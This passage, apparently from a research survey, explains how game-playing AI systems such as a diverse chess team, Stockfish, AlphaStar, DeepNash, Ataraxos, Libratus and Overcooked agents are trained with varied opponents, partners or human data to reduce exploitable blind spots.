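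| Penrose | 53 | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| Challenge | 15 | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |

Member 0 is the fairest comparison with AlphaZero, because both used one search and neither had a diversity reward. Member 0 did better on four of the five sets, even though the team's training games were divided among ten players. This suggests that training alongside different players helped it. But the researchers had the resources for only one full training run of each program, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the gain. With 1 million simulations, AlphaZero instead did better on the Challenge set, scoring 28.9 percent to member 0's 15.6 percent, a difference of about two puzzles.

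The "any member" column counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of the ten members solved it. Nobody could use this method on a new puzzle, since it requires knowing the answer. Zahavy and colleagues therefore also made the system choose a member by itself. All ten search the position, and *V^j* is the value that member *j* gives its best move. The rule that they mainly used selects

$$i = \arg\min_{j} V^j \quad \text{among members with} \quad V^j \ge \max_k V^k - g$$

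where *g* is a small margin calculated from how much uncertainty remains in the searches. If three members report values of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.45 and the margin is 0.03, the system picks the member with 0.60. The highest estimate is the most likely to be an exaggeration, so the rule avoids it when another is nearly as good.

This method of choosing solved about 18 more of the Hard Talkchess puzzles than member 0 did, a gain of 9.2 percentage points. It did not improve on member 0 in the Penrose and Challenge sets, although some members had found more of the answers.

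This rule works when the member with the solution has found a winning move, but fortresses are an especially difficult case because the rule favors high values. If nine members wrongly evaluate a position as winning and one correctly evaluates it as a draw, the correct estimate is by far the lowest, so the system chooses one of the nine.

The Penrose scores are also poor for a reason unrelated to teams. The researchers' solutions list 46 of the 53 positions as draws, so a program that called every position a draw would score 87 percent, far more than any program in the table.

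### Ten attempts against one

Counting a puzzle as solved when any member solves it makes a team look better even if its members have no real differences. Suppose a program has a 30 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each try, and its tries are independent. The chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is then 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent. Real searches by one program are far from independent, but they break ties at random and sometimes choose different moves. Adding a member also can't lower the score, because wrong answers aren't penalized.

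As a control, the researchers gave member 0 as many attempts at each Lichess puzzle as the team had members, with different random choices in the search each time. The diverse team solved more puzzles at every team size and amount of search they tried, both when one correct attempt was enough and when the system had to choose a single answer. The differences between members therefore helped beyond the benefit of extra attempts. But this experiment used smaller teams with less training, and it did not include the fortresses.

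Part of the benefit came from using the diversity reward during play. The team gained less when the researchers removed the reward from the search and had every member try only to win. Some members had apparently found solutions because the reward led them to examine different moves, not because they evaluated positions better.

Another comparison used plain AlphaZero programs trained separately from different random starting parameters. Three of these together also solved more puzzles than one did, so some variety arises without special effort. Three diverse teams solved considerably more, but each team had five members, so the diverse teams apparently got 15 attempts while the plain programs got three.

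The ten searches also use ten times as much computation as one, so with 1 million simulations each, the ten members use 10 million in total. With that total, the system's chosen member solved 94.3 percent of the Lichess puzzles, slightly more than AlphaZero alone solved with 100 million. This is strong evidence that variety can help more than a longer search. But on the other four puzzle sets, AlphaZero's long search did better than the chosen member.

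Stockfish 15 solved more puzzles than the system's chosen member on every set, and more than all ten members combined on four of the five. Some of this advantage is artificial, because the solutions to the Lichess and STS puzzles were verified with Stockfish. Stockfish's developers did not check its play for diversity, but its search differs from AlphaZero's far more than the ten members' searches differ from one another.

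The researchers also tested Crystal, a version of Stockfish with extra code for detecting fortresses. With two minutes per move, it solved 54.5 percent of the Penrose set, compared with 42.3 percent for Stockfish 15. With 20 minutes, the difference was two percentage points. As with KataGo's ladder module, a developer who knew about the weakness could write code to address it directly.

### Choosing a player for each opening

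Zahavy and colleagues also played the team against AlphaZero from 74 opening positions. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler selected openings that give one side a large advantage, which reduces the number of draws. Both sides used 400 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second. The researchers repeated the games with 500 random seeds.

| Who played for the team | Score against AlphaZero | Advantage in Elo points |
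|---|---|---|
| Member 0 in every opening | 54.3% | 30 |
| A member chosen for each opening from other games | 57.2% | 50 |
| The best member for each opening, chosen in hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

All ten members were individually stronger than AlphaZero, by 21 to 30 Elo points (the usual unit of chess ratings), so the diversity reward did not seriously weaken any of them. Member 0 was the best overall but not the best in any single opening.

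The researchers chose the member that had scored best from the same opening in 499 repetitions, then tested that choice in the remaining one. This avoids the flaw in the "any member" score, because the choice doesn't depend on the result being tested. The 20-point gap between 30 and 50 is therefore good evidence that the members specialize.

The method is less useful in an unfamiliar position, though, because it needs hundreds of earlier games from the same opening against the same opponent to choose a player, and can't choose one from the position alone. The match also measured only strength. None of the opponents was an adversary trained to beat the team, so the result doesn't show whether ten players are harder to exploit than one. An adversary might find the team's weakest player and try to steer the game toward positions where the system chooses it.

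### Stockfish and Leela's data

A team needs every member during play. Developers can instead train a single player on games from a different program, and that player then needs only one search. Stockfish's developers have done this since 2021, using data from Leela Chess Zero, the program whose endgame mistakes researchers have counted with tablebases.

Leela has a large network and examines relatively few positions, while Stockfish examines far more and evaluates them with a small, fast network called an NNUE. When the Stockfish project announced version 13 in early 2021, it said the two teams would work together on open data and training tools.

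On June 14, 2021, Stockfish adopted a network trained on positions from Leela's self-play games. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) calls this the first concrete result of the collaboration. The developers' record of the change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021), reports a gain of 3.6 Elo points (±3.3) in 10,000 fast games and 2.7 points (±2.4) in 10,000 slower games.

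For version 14, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. The program became much stronger, but its network was also larger and had a new design, so the data can't account for all of the gain. In a later test that isolated the effect of the data, the gain was about 20 Elo points, according to the forum discussion *Leela data worth +20 elo* (Schröder and Kappe, 2022).

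In the same discussion, the Stockfish developer Tomasz Sobczyk said that each position in the mixed training data kept the evaluation of the program it came from. He said that training on Stockfish's data first and then on the mixture always worked better than using the mixture from the start, and he called the reason a mystery. Dietrich Kappe had tried to combine data from two programs of his own, and the result was always worse than using the better source alone.

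The training target for a position combined an evaluation with the result of the game:

$$\text{target} = \lambda\,\sigma(\text{evaluation}) + (1 - \lambda)\,\text{result}$$

The function σ converts the evaluation into an expected result, and this λ is a weight unrelated to the λ in the diverse team. Sobczyk reported that by 2022 the best value of λ for mixed data was 1, which leaves out the game's result. The network then learns to reproduce Leela's or Stockfish's evaluation of a position, even if the game ended differently.

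The developers had also begun to skip positions at random, and they were more likely to skip those whose evaluation disagreed with the game's result. This made the program slightly stronger, presumably because many of the disagreements came from later mistakes. But a disagreement also arises when a program wrongly evaluates a position as winning and then loses or draws, so the filter may remove some of the best evidence of blind spots. Tsai and colleagues did the opposite in Go, restarting training games from the positions where evaluation and result disagreed most.

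The developers chose these methods by playing versions of Stockfish against each other, which measures strength. The only comparison of blind spots is indirect. Zahavy and colleagues tested Stockfish 8, which had no neural network, and Stockfish 15, which had trained on Leela's data. With 20 minutes per move, Stockfish 8 solved 32.2 percent of the Penrose set and 73.9 percent of Hard Talkchess, while Stockfish 15 solved 56.6 and 87.6 percent. The newer version has fewer of these blind spots, but it also has more than five years of other improvements.

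Variety in the starting positions had a more specific effect, helping most in the kind of game that was added to the training data. In Fischer random chess, the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, and in the doubly random form each side has its own order. In 2022 the developers added doubly random games to the last stage of training. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu* records a gain of 41 Elo points in doubly random chess and 16 in the ordinary Fischer form.

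Stockfish has since relied more on Leela. The training process for version 18, released in 2026, could use over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. The Stockfish team reports that this version evaluates fortresses "significantly better", but it credits changes to the search and gives no figures. For version 19, the team used hundreds of billions of positions and replaced all their evaluations with those of one strong Leela network. The positions may be varied, but every evaluation now comes from the same network, so a kind of position it misjudges will have the wrong evaluation wherever it occurs.

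Kappe regretted in 2022 that nobody had trained a modern network purely on Stockfish data from before the collaboration. He was interested in how strong it would be, but it would also have been a useful control for studying blind spots. Testing it and the mixed-data network on the Penrose set, with the same search, would show whether training on Leela's evaluations had removed any of Stockfish's errors or added new ones.

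## StarCraft II: human games and a league of opponents

Stockfish learned from another program's data, and KataGo trained on positions that people supplied. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II, learned from human games and also trained against a population of different opponents, and DeepMind measured how much each contributed. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the finished version, which ranked above 99.8 percent of human players. It was not superhuman, so its weaknesses are less surprising than KataGo's.

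### Why self-play goes in circles in StarCraft

In a standard game of StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, construct buildings and produce armies in real time, not in turns, until one of them has lost every building. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. A game takes thousands of actions, and AlphaStar chooses each one from roughly 10^26 possibilities.

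Players see only what is near their own units, so they often have to choose an army before they know what the opponent is building. No single army is best. DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar*, about the finished program, illustrates this with three Protoss units. Roughly speaking, immortals beat stalkers, stalkers beat void rays, and void rays beat immortals because void rays fly and immortals can shoot only at ground targets.

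Self-play can therefore cycle through these armies as it does through rock, paper and scissors. Each army in StarCraft also takes a lot of skill to use, and the program may have lost its skill with stalkers by the time it needs them again.

Self-play can also drop a strategy before learning it properly. For example, an expert using void rays might beat a program that relies on immortals in 80 percent of games, while the program's own first attempts with void rays might win only 10 percent. Training therefore makes void rays rarer, so the program gets even less practice with them. Once both copies of the program have stopped building void rays, neither learns to defend against them.

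DeepMind found that even fictitious play, in which an agent trains against a mixture of its earlier versions, did not produce strong StarCraft agents, perhaps because the agent never faces a strategy that none of those versions learned.

### MaNa's win over an early version

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the results that January, explains that the version was a set of agents from a league that had trained against one another for 14 days. Each professional played five games, each against a different agent, so a weakness he noticed in one agent might be missing from the next.

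MaNa played one more game, live, against a new prototype on January 24, 2019, and won. TLO commented that AlphaStar is very hard to play without previous experience because it plays so differently from people (Fortune, 2019). MaNa had some experience by the live game, at least with related agents.

AlphaStar couldn't handle harassment with a warp prism, a flying transport, according to a viewer in a live discussion archived by gwern. MaNa threatened AlphaStar's base with a small force, withdrew when AlphaStar turned its army around to deal with it, and then came back. According to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019), AlphaStar made the same mistake repeatedly while its economy fell behind. MaNa then attacked with his main army. AlphaStar could probably have freed the rest of its army by leaving a few units at home that could shoot down the transport.

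The repetition suggests a blind spot more than a single slip would. But this was only one game, and the prototype had trained for only seven days. It was also the first version to play in public with a camera, so it had to choose which part of the map to view, as people do. The December agents could see all visible units at once.

DeepMind's internal ratings had not shown this weakness. The camera version had a rating of more than 7,000 points, almost the same as the unrestricted version and well above the estimates for both professionals. Those ratings came mostly from games between AlphaStar's own agents, which may never have harassed one another in this way.

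### What AlphaStar took from human games

For the finished version, Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network to predict the actions in 971,000 games by players from the top 22 percent. They then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Imitation alone made the network better than 84 percent of ranked players.

It was the starting point for every agent's reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from winning and losing. The agents could easily have stopped playing like humans during this stage, so the researchers kept human play in training in two ways.

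One was a penalty that grows as an agent's action probabilities move away from those of the imitating network. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. An agent can still depart from human habits, but it has to win enough games by doing so to outweigh the penalty.

The other used build orders. From each human game, the researchers recorded the first 20 units and buildings a player made, and everything the player built or researched during the game. In some training games, a main agent received one of these records and an extra reward for following it. For the build order, the reward depended on the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the agent's build order into the recorded one.

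Suppose a human player built a gateway, a cybernetics core and then a stargate, which produces void rays. If AlphaStar builds a robotics facility instead of the stargate, the distance between the two build orders is one, and AlphaStar loses a little of the reward. It therefore keeps practising void rays even while it loses more games with them than it wins. In its games against people, AlphaStar received no build order and chose its own strategy.

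### Three kinds of agent

DeepMind compares the league to training with friends, where a good partner plays whatever exposes a friend's weaknesses rather than trying to beat everyone. The league had main agents, whose task was to beat every opponent, and two kinds of exploiter, whose task was to expose weaknesses. As the agents learned, frozen copies of them were added as permanent opponents, and after 44 days the league contained almost 900 players.

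| Agents in training | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Reset to the imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | Current main agents (35% of games), all saved players (50%), and old main exploiters and main-agent copies that now beat it (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, with some games against older copies while it wins less than 20% | After it wins over 70% against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
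| 6 league exploiters | All saved players | After it wins over 70% against every player, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

A main exploiter resembles the adversary that beat KataGo. It only needs to beat the current main agents and can be poor against everyone else. The main agents later train against a saved copy of it and learn to counter its attack. A league exploiter instead searches directly for correlated blind spots by looking for a strategy that no player in the league can beat.

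The resets encourage exploiters to find new attacks instead of refining old ones. When researchers alternated attack and defence with KataGo, the adversary started each round from its previous attack, and all nine adversaries attacked loops.

The search may still miss some attacks. A main exploiter trains for at most 4 billion steps before its reset, whereas KataGo's original adversary made little progress for a long time before it found an attack that worked against deep searches. Every exploiter also starts from the same imitation of human play, which makes attacks that no person would try harder to find.

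### Favoring opponents who are hard to beat

A league of 900 players wastes many games if it chooses opponents at random, because a main agent beats most of them nearly every time. AlphaStar instead used prioritized fictitious self-play. Agent *A* plays the saved opponent *B* with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$$

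The sum is over all candidates *C*, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly the rule favors difficult opponents. An opponent that *A* always beats has a weight of zero. Exploiters that are still learning use a different function, *x*(1 − *x*), which favors opponents near their own level.

The example below has three opponents and uses *p* = 2.

| *A*'s win rate against the opponent | Share of games, chosen equally | Share with (1 − *x*)² | Share with *x*(1 − *x*) |
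|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33.3% | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 28.0% | 54.6% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 71.7% | 35.0% |

The effect is larger in a big league. Suppose *A* beats 99 opponents 95 percent of the time and one exploiter 20 percent of the time. If every opponent is equally likely to be chosen, *A* meets the exploiter in 1 game out of 100, and learning to win half of those games would raise its average win rate by only 0.3 percentage points. With (1 − *x*)² weighting, it meets the exploiter in about 72 percent of its games. This shifts training from raising *A*'s average win rate toward raising its lowest win rate against any player already in the league.

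### Average strength and the worst matchup

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this system on one map, with only Protoss players and shorter training. They rated each version by its games against a fixed set of test agents. On this scale, a bot that never acts has 0 points, StarCraft's built-in "very easy" bot has 418, and its built-in "elite" bot has 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
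| None, reinforcement learning only | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program was weaker than the very easy bot. More training might have helped, but the result shows how hard it is to discover a working StarCraft strategy by trial and error. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and overtook the versions that had learned from people.

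Training on wins and losses after imitation gained only 84 points over imitation alone, while the penalty added 380. Keeping human play in training therefore mattered far more than starting from it. A developer who trains a network on human games and then switches to self-play alone may lose much of the benefit.

These figures are all averages over the test agents. The paper does not report how the human data changed AlphaStar's worst results, so the figures are strong evidence that human games made the program stronger but only indirect evidence about blind spots. The build orders could plausibly have removed some blind spots by keeping more strategies in use during training, though the penalty could also have preserved blind spots that people share.

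To test the choice of opponents, the researchers measured something close to a worst matchup. They took each version's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, chosen equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, with the hardest favored | 1,273 | 70% |
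| Current version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play came within 21 points of the best method on average strength, but it typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its past versions. Replacing half its games with games against difficult past opponents fixed this. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have had little reason to make the change. The first row also shows that a high minimum win rate against past versions doesn't make a program good, since those versions may have been weak.

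The other comparison varied the types of agents in the league. Main agents trained in a league without exploiters had a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The test agents included some early league exploiters from the full training run, so training with exploiters may have prepared the main agents for similar opponents.

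Vinyals and colleagues measured exploitability by relative population performance, which is one league's expected win rate against another when each uses the mixture of its own players that is hardest for the other to beat. For example, one league might contain only rock and paper while the other has rock, paper and scissors, with a tie worth half a win. The first league does best by playing paper two thirds of the time, but its expected win rate is still only 33 percent because it has nothing that beats paper.

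On this measure, main agents alone scored 6 percent, a league with main exploiters 35 percent, and a league with both kinds of exploiter 62 percent. The improvement is much larger than the change in ratings, which suggests that exploiters do more to close gaps than to improve average play. But the score belongs to the whole league, including the exploiters, whereas people later played against a single main agent. Some of the gain would disappear if that agent played alone.

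The full training run gives some evidence about the main agents themselves. The main exploiters did worse against them as training went on. Each main exploiter starts again after a reset, so this is a little like attacking the main agents with a series of new adversaries, although these had limited time and a changing target. The main agents also improved against 17 strategies held out of the league, such as an early cannon rush.

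The exploiters did provide different opposition. Among the Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter and about 200 that involved only main agents, though there were also fewer possible combinations of main agents. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* grouped 888 of the league's players by their results and found that specialised exploiters largely formed their own cluster.

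### Results against people

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part. It used the in-game camera and could make at most 22 actions in five seconds. The final version won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Its ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg put it in Grandmaster, the highest human league, with all three races.

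AlphaStar's win rate on the ladder varied somewhat between matchups. As Zerg, it won five of six games against other Zerg players but only five of ten against Terran. These samples are too small to show whether it was particularly weak against Terran.

The anonymity made the experiment a fair test of strength but a poor test of blind spots. People didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so they rarely had a reason to try the same trick twice. DeepMind stopped an earlier evaluation after 50 games, when players began to recognise the program. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". MaNa, who advised the team, said that as a professional he could still spot some of the finished system's weaknesses.

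### How many opponents are enough

AlphaStar's league belongs to a family of methods that train players against a growing population. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes a general form of these methods, policy-space response oracles, which the chess team's matchmaker came from. The developer keeps a set of players and a table of how each does against the others. An algorithm uses the table to calculate a mixture of opponents. Reinforcement learning then trains a new player, the oracle, to beat that mixture, and the new player joins the set.

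In rock-paper-scissors, a set that starts with rock first adds paper. If the algorithm calculates an equilibrium of the table, the mixture is then all paper, since paper beats rock. The next oracle is therefore scissors. With all three in the set, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time. Nothing beats this mixture on average, so the process stops instead of cycling.

The result depends on the mixture of opponents. Training cycles endlessly if the mixture contains only the newest player, and it resembles fictitious play if all players are weighted equally. AlphaStar's league uses its own matchmaking rules and adds exploiters with separate targets.

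A population of opponents can also supplement self-play. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents to detect patterns in an opponent's choices over many rounds. An agent played some games against one of 43 bots and the rest against a second learning agent. The second agent was meant to keep the first from learning ways to beat the bots that a capable learner could exploit. The best agent and an established bot called Greenberg scored similarly against many opponents but very differently against several, which an average score could easily hide.

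Czempin and Gleave's *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) is the most direct test of population size, because they trained new adversaries against the finished agents. Earlier adversaries in simulated robot games had beaten their victims by behaving strangely, such as by falling over and curling into a ball. Training a victim against one such adversary protected it from that adversary but not from a new one. Czempin and Gleave suspected that the victims had seen too little variety.

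The researchers trained each victim against several opponents with the same design and goal, differing only in their random starting parameters. The first game was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. The researchers trained the victims for 25 million steps and then trained each new adversary for up to 50 million.

Against victims trained by self-play, an adversary came out ahead after fewer than 15 million training steps on average. Victims trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents generally took more steps to beat as the population grew, and those trained against 80 took almost twice as many as the self-play victims. But each extra opponent helped less, and adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Some self-play victims were robust, and adversaries that kept training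 against self-play victims often got worse, perhaps because the adversaries' training was unstable.

The defence also took far more training than the attack. Training a victim and 80 opponents for 25 million steps each takes about 2 billion steps. An adversary that succeeds after just under 30 million steps has used about 1.5 percent as many. Czempin and Gleave argue that this extra training is often acceptable because a developer can limit an attacker's access to the program, and because more self-play helps little once a program has stopped improving.

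Their second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks. The defender knows which one is the target, and the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. Adversaries could not exploit self-play agents in the original game, but they could after the researchers added a channel with 50 possible messages, which a perfect player would ignore. Training against two opponents made the aggressor much harder to exploit, and training against 16 was no better.

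Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. Simple Push allows only a handful, far fewer than StarCraft or Go. Opponents that differ only in their starting parameters may also converge on similar strategies, so Czempin and Gleave suggest making them as different as possible, as the diversity reward did for the chess team.

### Aiming directly at an equilibrium

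Instead of building a population, other developers try to make self-play settle on a stable strategy. Their best test case is Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. A player who always hides the flag in the same corner is easy to exploit, so good play requires randomness, as in rock-paper-scissors.

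Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind introduced DeepNash in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It learned an approximate Nash equilibrium through self-play, without search. Its method, regularized Nash dynamics, adds a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. The penalty reduces self-play's circling among strategies, so that it settles at a fixed point. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. AlphaStar's penalty has a similar form, but its reference is human play.

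DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third there. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) questions how much this result proves, because most strong players had left the site and those who remained didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the top players it met.

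Sokota and colleagues were presenting a rival program, but the details of the test support their criticism. They designed the evaluation of their own program, Ataraxos, to give a person a chance to exploit it. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games over three weeks. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him and received extra money for every win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

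Ataraxos learned from scratch, without human games or a league. A penalty during training pulls its policy toward one that moves pieces at random, strongly at first and more weakly later. When the researchers reduced this penalty too quickly, the program improved fast but then lost its variety of moves, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Its final training cost less than $8,000, while the researchers estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

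Ataraxos needs a similar penalty when it searches during a game. It guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move with its own network on both sides, and then adjusts its move probabilities. Search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the researchers removed the penalty for departing from the trained network's choices, the rating with search dropped to 1,733, because the search exploited peculiarities of its own network that other opponents didn't share.

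Plain self-play has now reached superhuman strength in a real-time strategy game without a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, with wins and losses as its only reward. Generals.io has hidden information and requires long-term planning, though it is much simpler than StarCraft. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 and came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month public trial.

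These long series are better evidence against easily exploitable weaknesses than AlphaStar's anonymous games. But a person who plays 20 or even 256 games explores far less than an adversary that trains on millions.

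## Poker, Overcooked and Diplomacy: learning from people compared with learning from varied partners

People can help repair a program while playing against it. In January 2017 the poker program Libratus played four professionals for 20 days. It used their bets to find where its strategy was too coarse, then calculated better answers overnight without imitating their play. Researchers working on the cooperative game Overcooked and the board game Diplomacy instead trained programs using models of how people play. The Overcooked experiments also directly compared human data with varied training partners.

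### Libratus's overnight repairs

Libratus plays heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with private cards and bets of almost any size. The game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to work out in advance. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) that Libratus first played against itself in a simplified version with a limited choice of bets, which produced a strategy they call the blueprint.

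If an opponent made an early bet that was not in the blueprint, Libratus usually rounded it to a nearby size. Treating $101 as $100 does little harm, but the best response to $150 may be quite different from the best response to $100 or $200. The blueprint contained many early bet sizes, so the gaps were small, but opponents could still look for them. Later in a hand, when fewer possibilities remained, Libratus calculated a new response to the exact bet.

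Each day, Libratus checked which bet sizes its four opponents had used most in the first betting round and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It typically chose three sizes and calculated responses to them overnight. If a calculation had converged by morning, Libratus added that bet size and its response to the blueprint. At three a night, that is fewer than 60 repairs in the whole match.

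The professionals supplied only the bet sizes, much as people supplied KataGo with starting positions but not the moves to play from them. Brown and Sandholm mostly avoided tailoring the strategy to their opponents' mistakes, because doing so makes a program easier to exploit. They describe the repairs as universal, meaning they work against any opponent. Some calculations assumed that an opponent would keep using the new bet size, but Libratus used those results only against opponents who bet that amount most of the time.

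Libratus beat the professionals by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes), and it beat each of them individually. This is strong evidence that the whole program was superhuman, but it does not show how much the repairs contributed. Even without the repairs, Libratus's blueprint and calculations during play beat the previous leading program by 0.063 big blinds per hand (±0.028).

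In a smaller experiment, Brown and Sandholm left one of three bet sizes out of a program's strategy, using a form of poker small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. When the program rounded the missing bet, its exploitability was 1.465 big blinds per hand. When it instead calculated a response to that specific bet during play, its exploitability fell to 0.119. Libratus's early gaps were much narrower, so each one presumably added far less exploitability.

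Another test shows that a program can become easier to exploit if it assumes that its opponent plays as it would. When Brown and Sandholm recalculated the last betting round on that assumption, exploitability fell from 0.091 to 0.006 big blinds per hand in one small game but rose from 0.041 to 0.397 in another. A safer calculation, which allowed for an opponent who changed strategy, reduced exploitability in all three games they tested.

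### Why self-play partners fail with people

Overcooked is a video game in which players cook together in a cramped kitchen. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version for two players. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery.

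The programs in these experiments are not superhuman, and their failures differ from KataGo's. In a ring-shaped kitchen, two cooks can both walk clockwise or both counterclockwise. Either convention works, but a cook who insists on one will keep colliding with a partner who prefers the other. This cook has misjudged only its partner, whereas a Go program that overlooks a capture has misjudged the position, so the experiments are indirect evidence about tactical blind spots. But training a program only with copies of itself can cause both kinds of failure.

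Carroll and colleagues use an example to explain why this matters more in cooperation. In a competitive game, a program chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points. Its opponent makes a mistake, and the program gets 7. In a cooperative game, the program chooses a move that earns both players 8 points if its partner replies correctly. The partner makes a mistake, and both get only 1.

To prepare an agent for such partners, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing 12 to 17 games in each of five kitchens. They divided the recordings into two sets and trained a model to imitate human play on each. The agent began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with one of these models. The researchers used the other model in place of people in tests.

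Ordinary self-play agents and agents from a small population that had trained together did very well with their own copies but much worse with the human stand-in. The agent that had trained with a model of human play did considerably better with the stand-in than either.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online and gave each person one kind of agent as a partner in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model did better than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned to work around an inflexible partner, which their fixed imitation of a person could not do.

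In one kitchen, for instance, the self-play agent used only the top pot. If a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. The agent trained with a human model learned to use both. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it could also carry onions in whichever direction the person chose.

Poor imitation limited the benefit of training with a human model. In the two kitchens where this training brought no clear gain, the model played poorly, and the agent learned to play with a partner that behaved differently from real people.

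The gains may instead have come from more varied training situations, because the imitation was more erratic than a self-play agent. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because their population of agents had failed in the same way as self-play. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

### Varied partners without human data

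Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, created that variety without recording any human play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, from different random starting parameters. They saved a copy of each agent before training, about halfway to its final score, and at the end of training. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all 96 copies, which no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

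Strouse and colleagues call this fictitious co-play. It uses earlier versions, as fictitious play does, but here they serve as partners with less skill.

The researchers also tried leaving out the earlier copies and varying the partners' network designs. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with partners not seen in training. The mixed agents in the third column differed in design and skill.

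| Partners in training | With a human stand-in | With mixed self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents with varied designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Finished agents and earlier copies | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Both kinds of variety | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Training with 32 skilled partners was therefore poor preparation for playing with less skilled ones. Adding earlier copies of the partners more than doubled the score with the human stand-in, but also adding different designs didn't raise it further. The number of partners mattered less. With earlier copies included, this score was 8.4 for four partners, 10.6 for 32 and 10.8 for 128.

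For comparison, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent on human data by pairing it with a model that imitated human play, following Carroll's method. They then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with the agent trained on human data, a self-play agent or an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together (*p* < 0.001 in each comparison). People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the one trained on human data, although the evidence was much weaker (*p* = 0.047).

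The agent trained on human data still did better than the self-play agent, as it had in Carroll's study. It delivered about as many dishes as the agent from the jointly trained population, but people preferred the human-data agent as a partner. Strouse and colleagues suspect that Carroll's population did badly because it had only three members, and these may have become too similar.

The agents' behavior helps to explain the result. People often stood still, which capable self-play agents seldom do, and an agent that has trained with beginners is used to getting around an idle partner. The fictitious co-play agent also used the two cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

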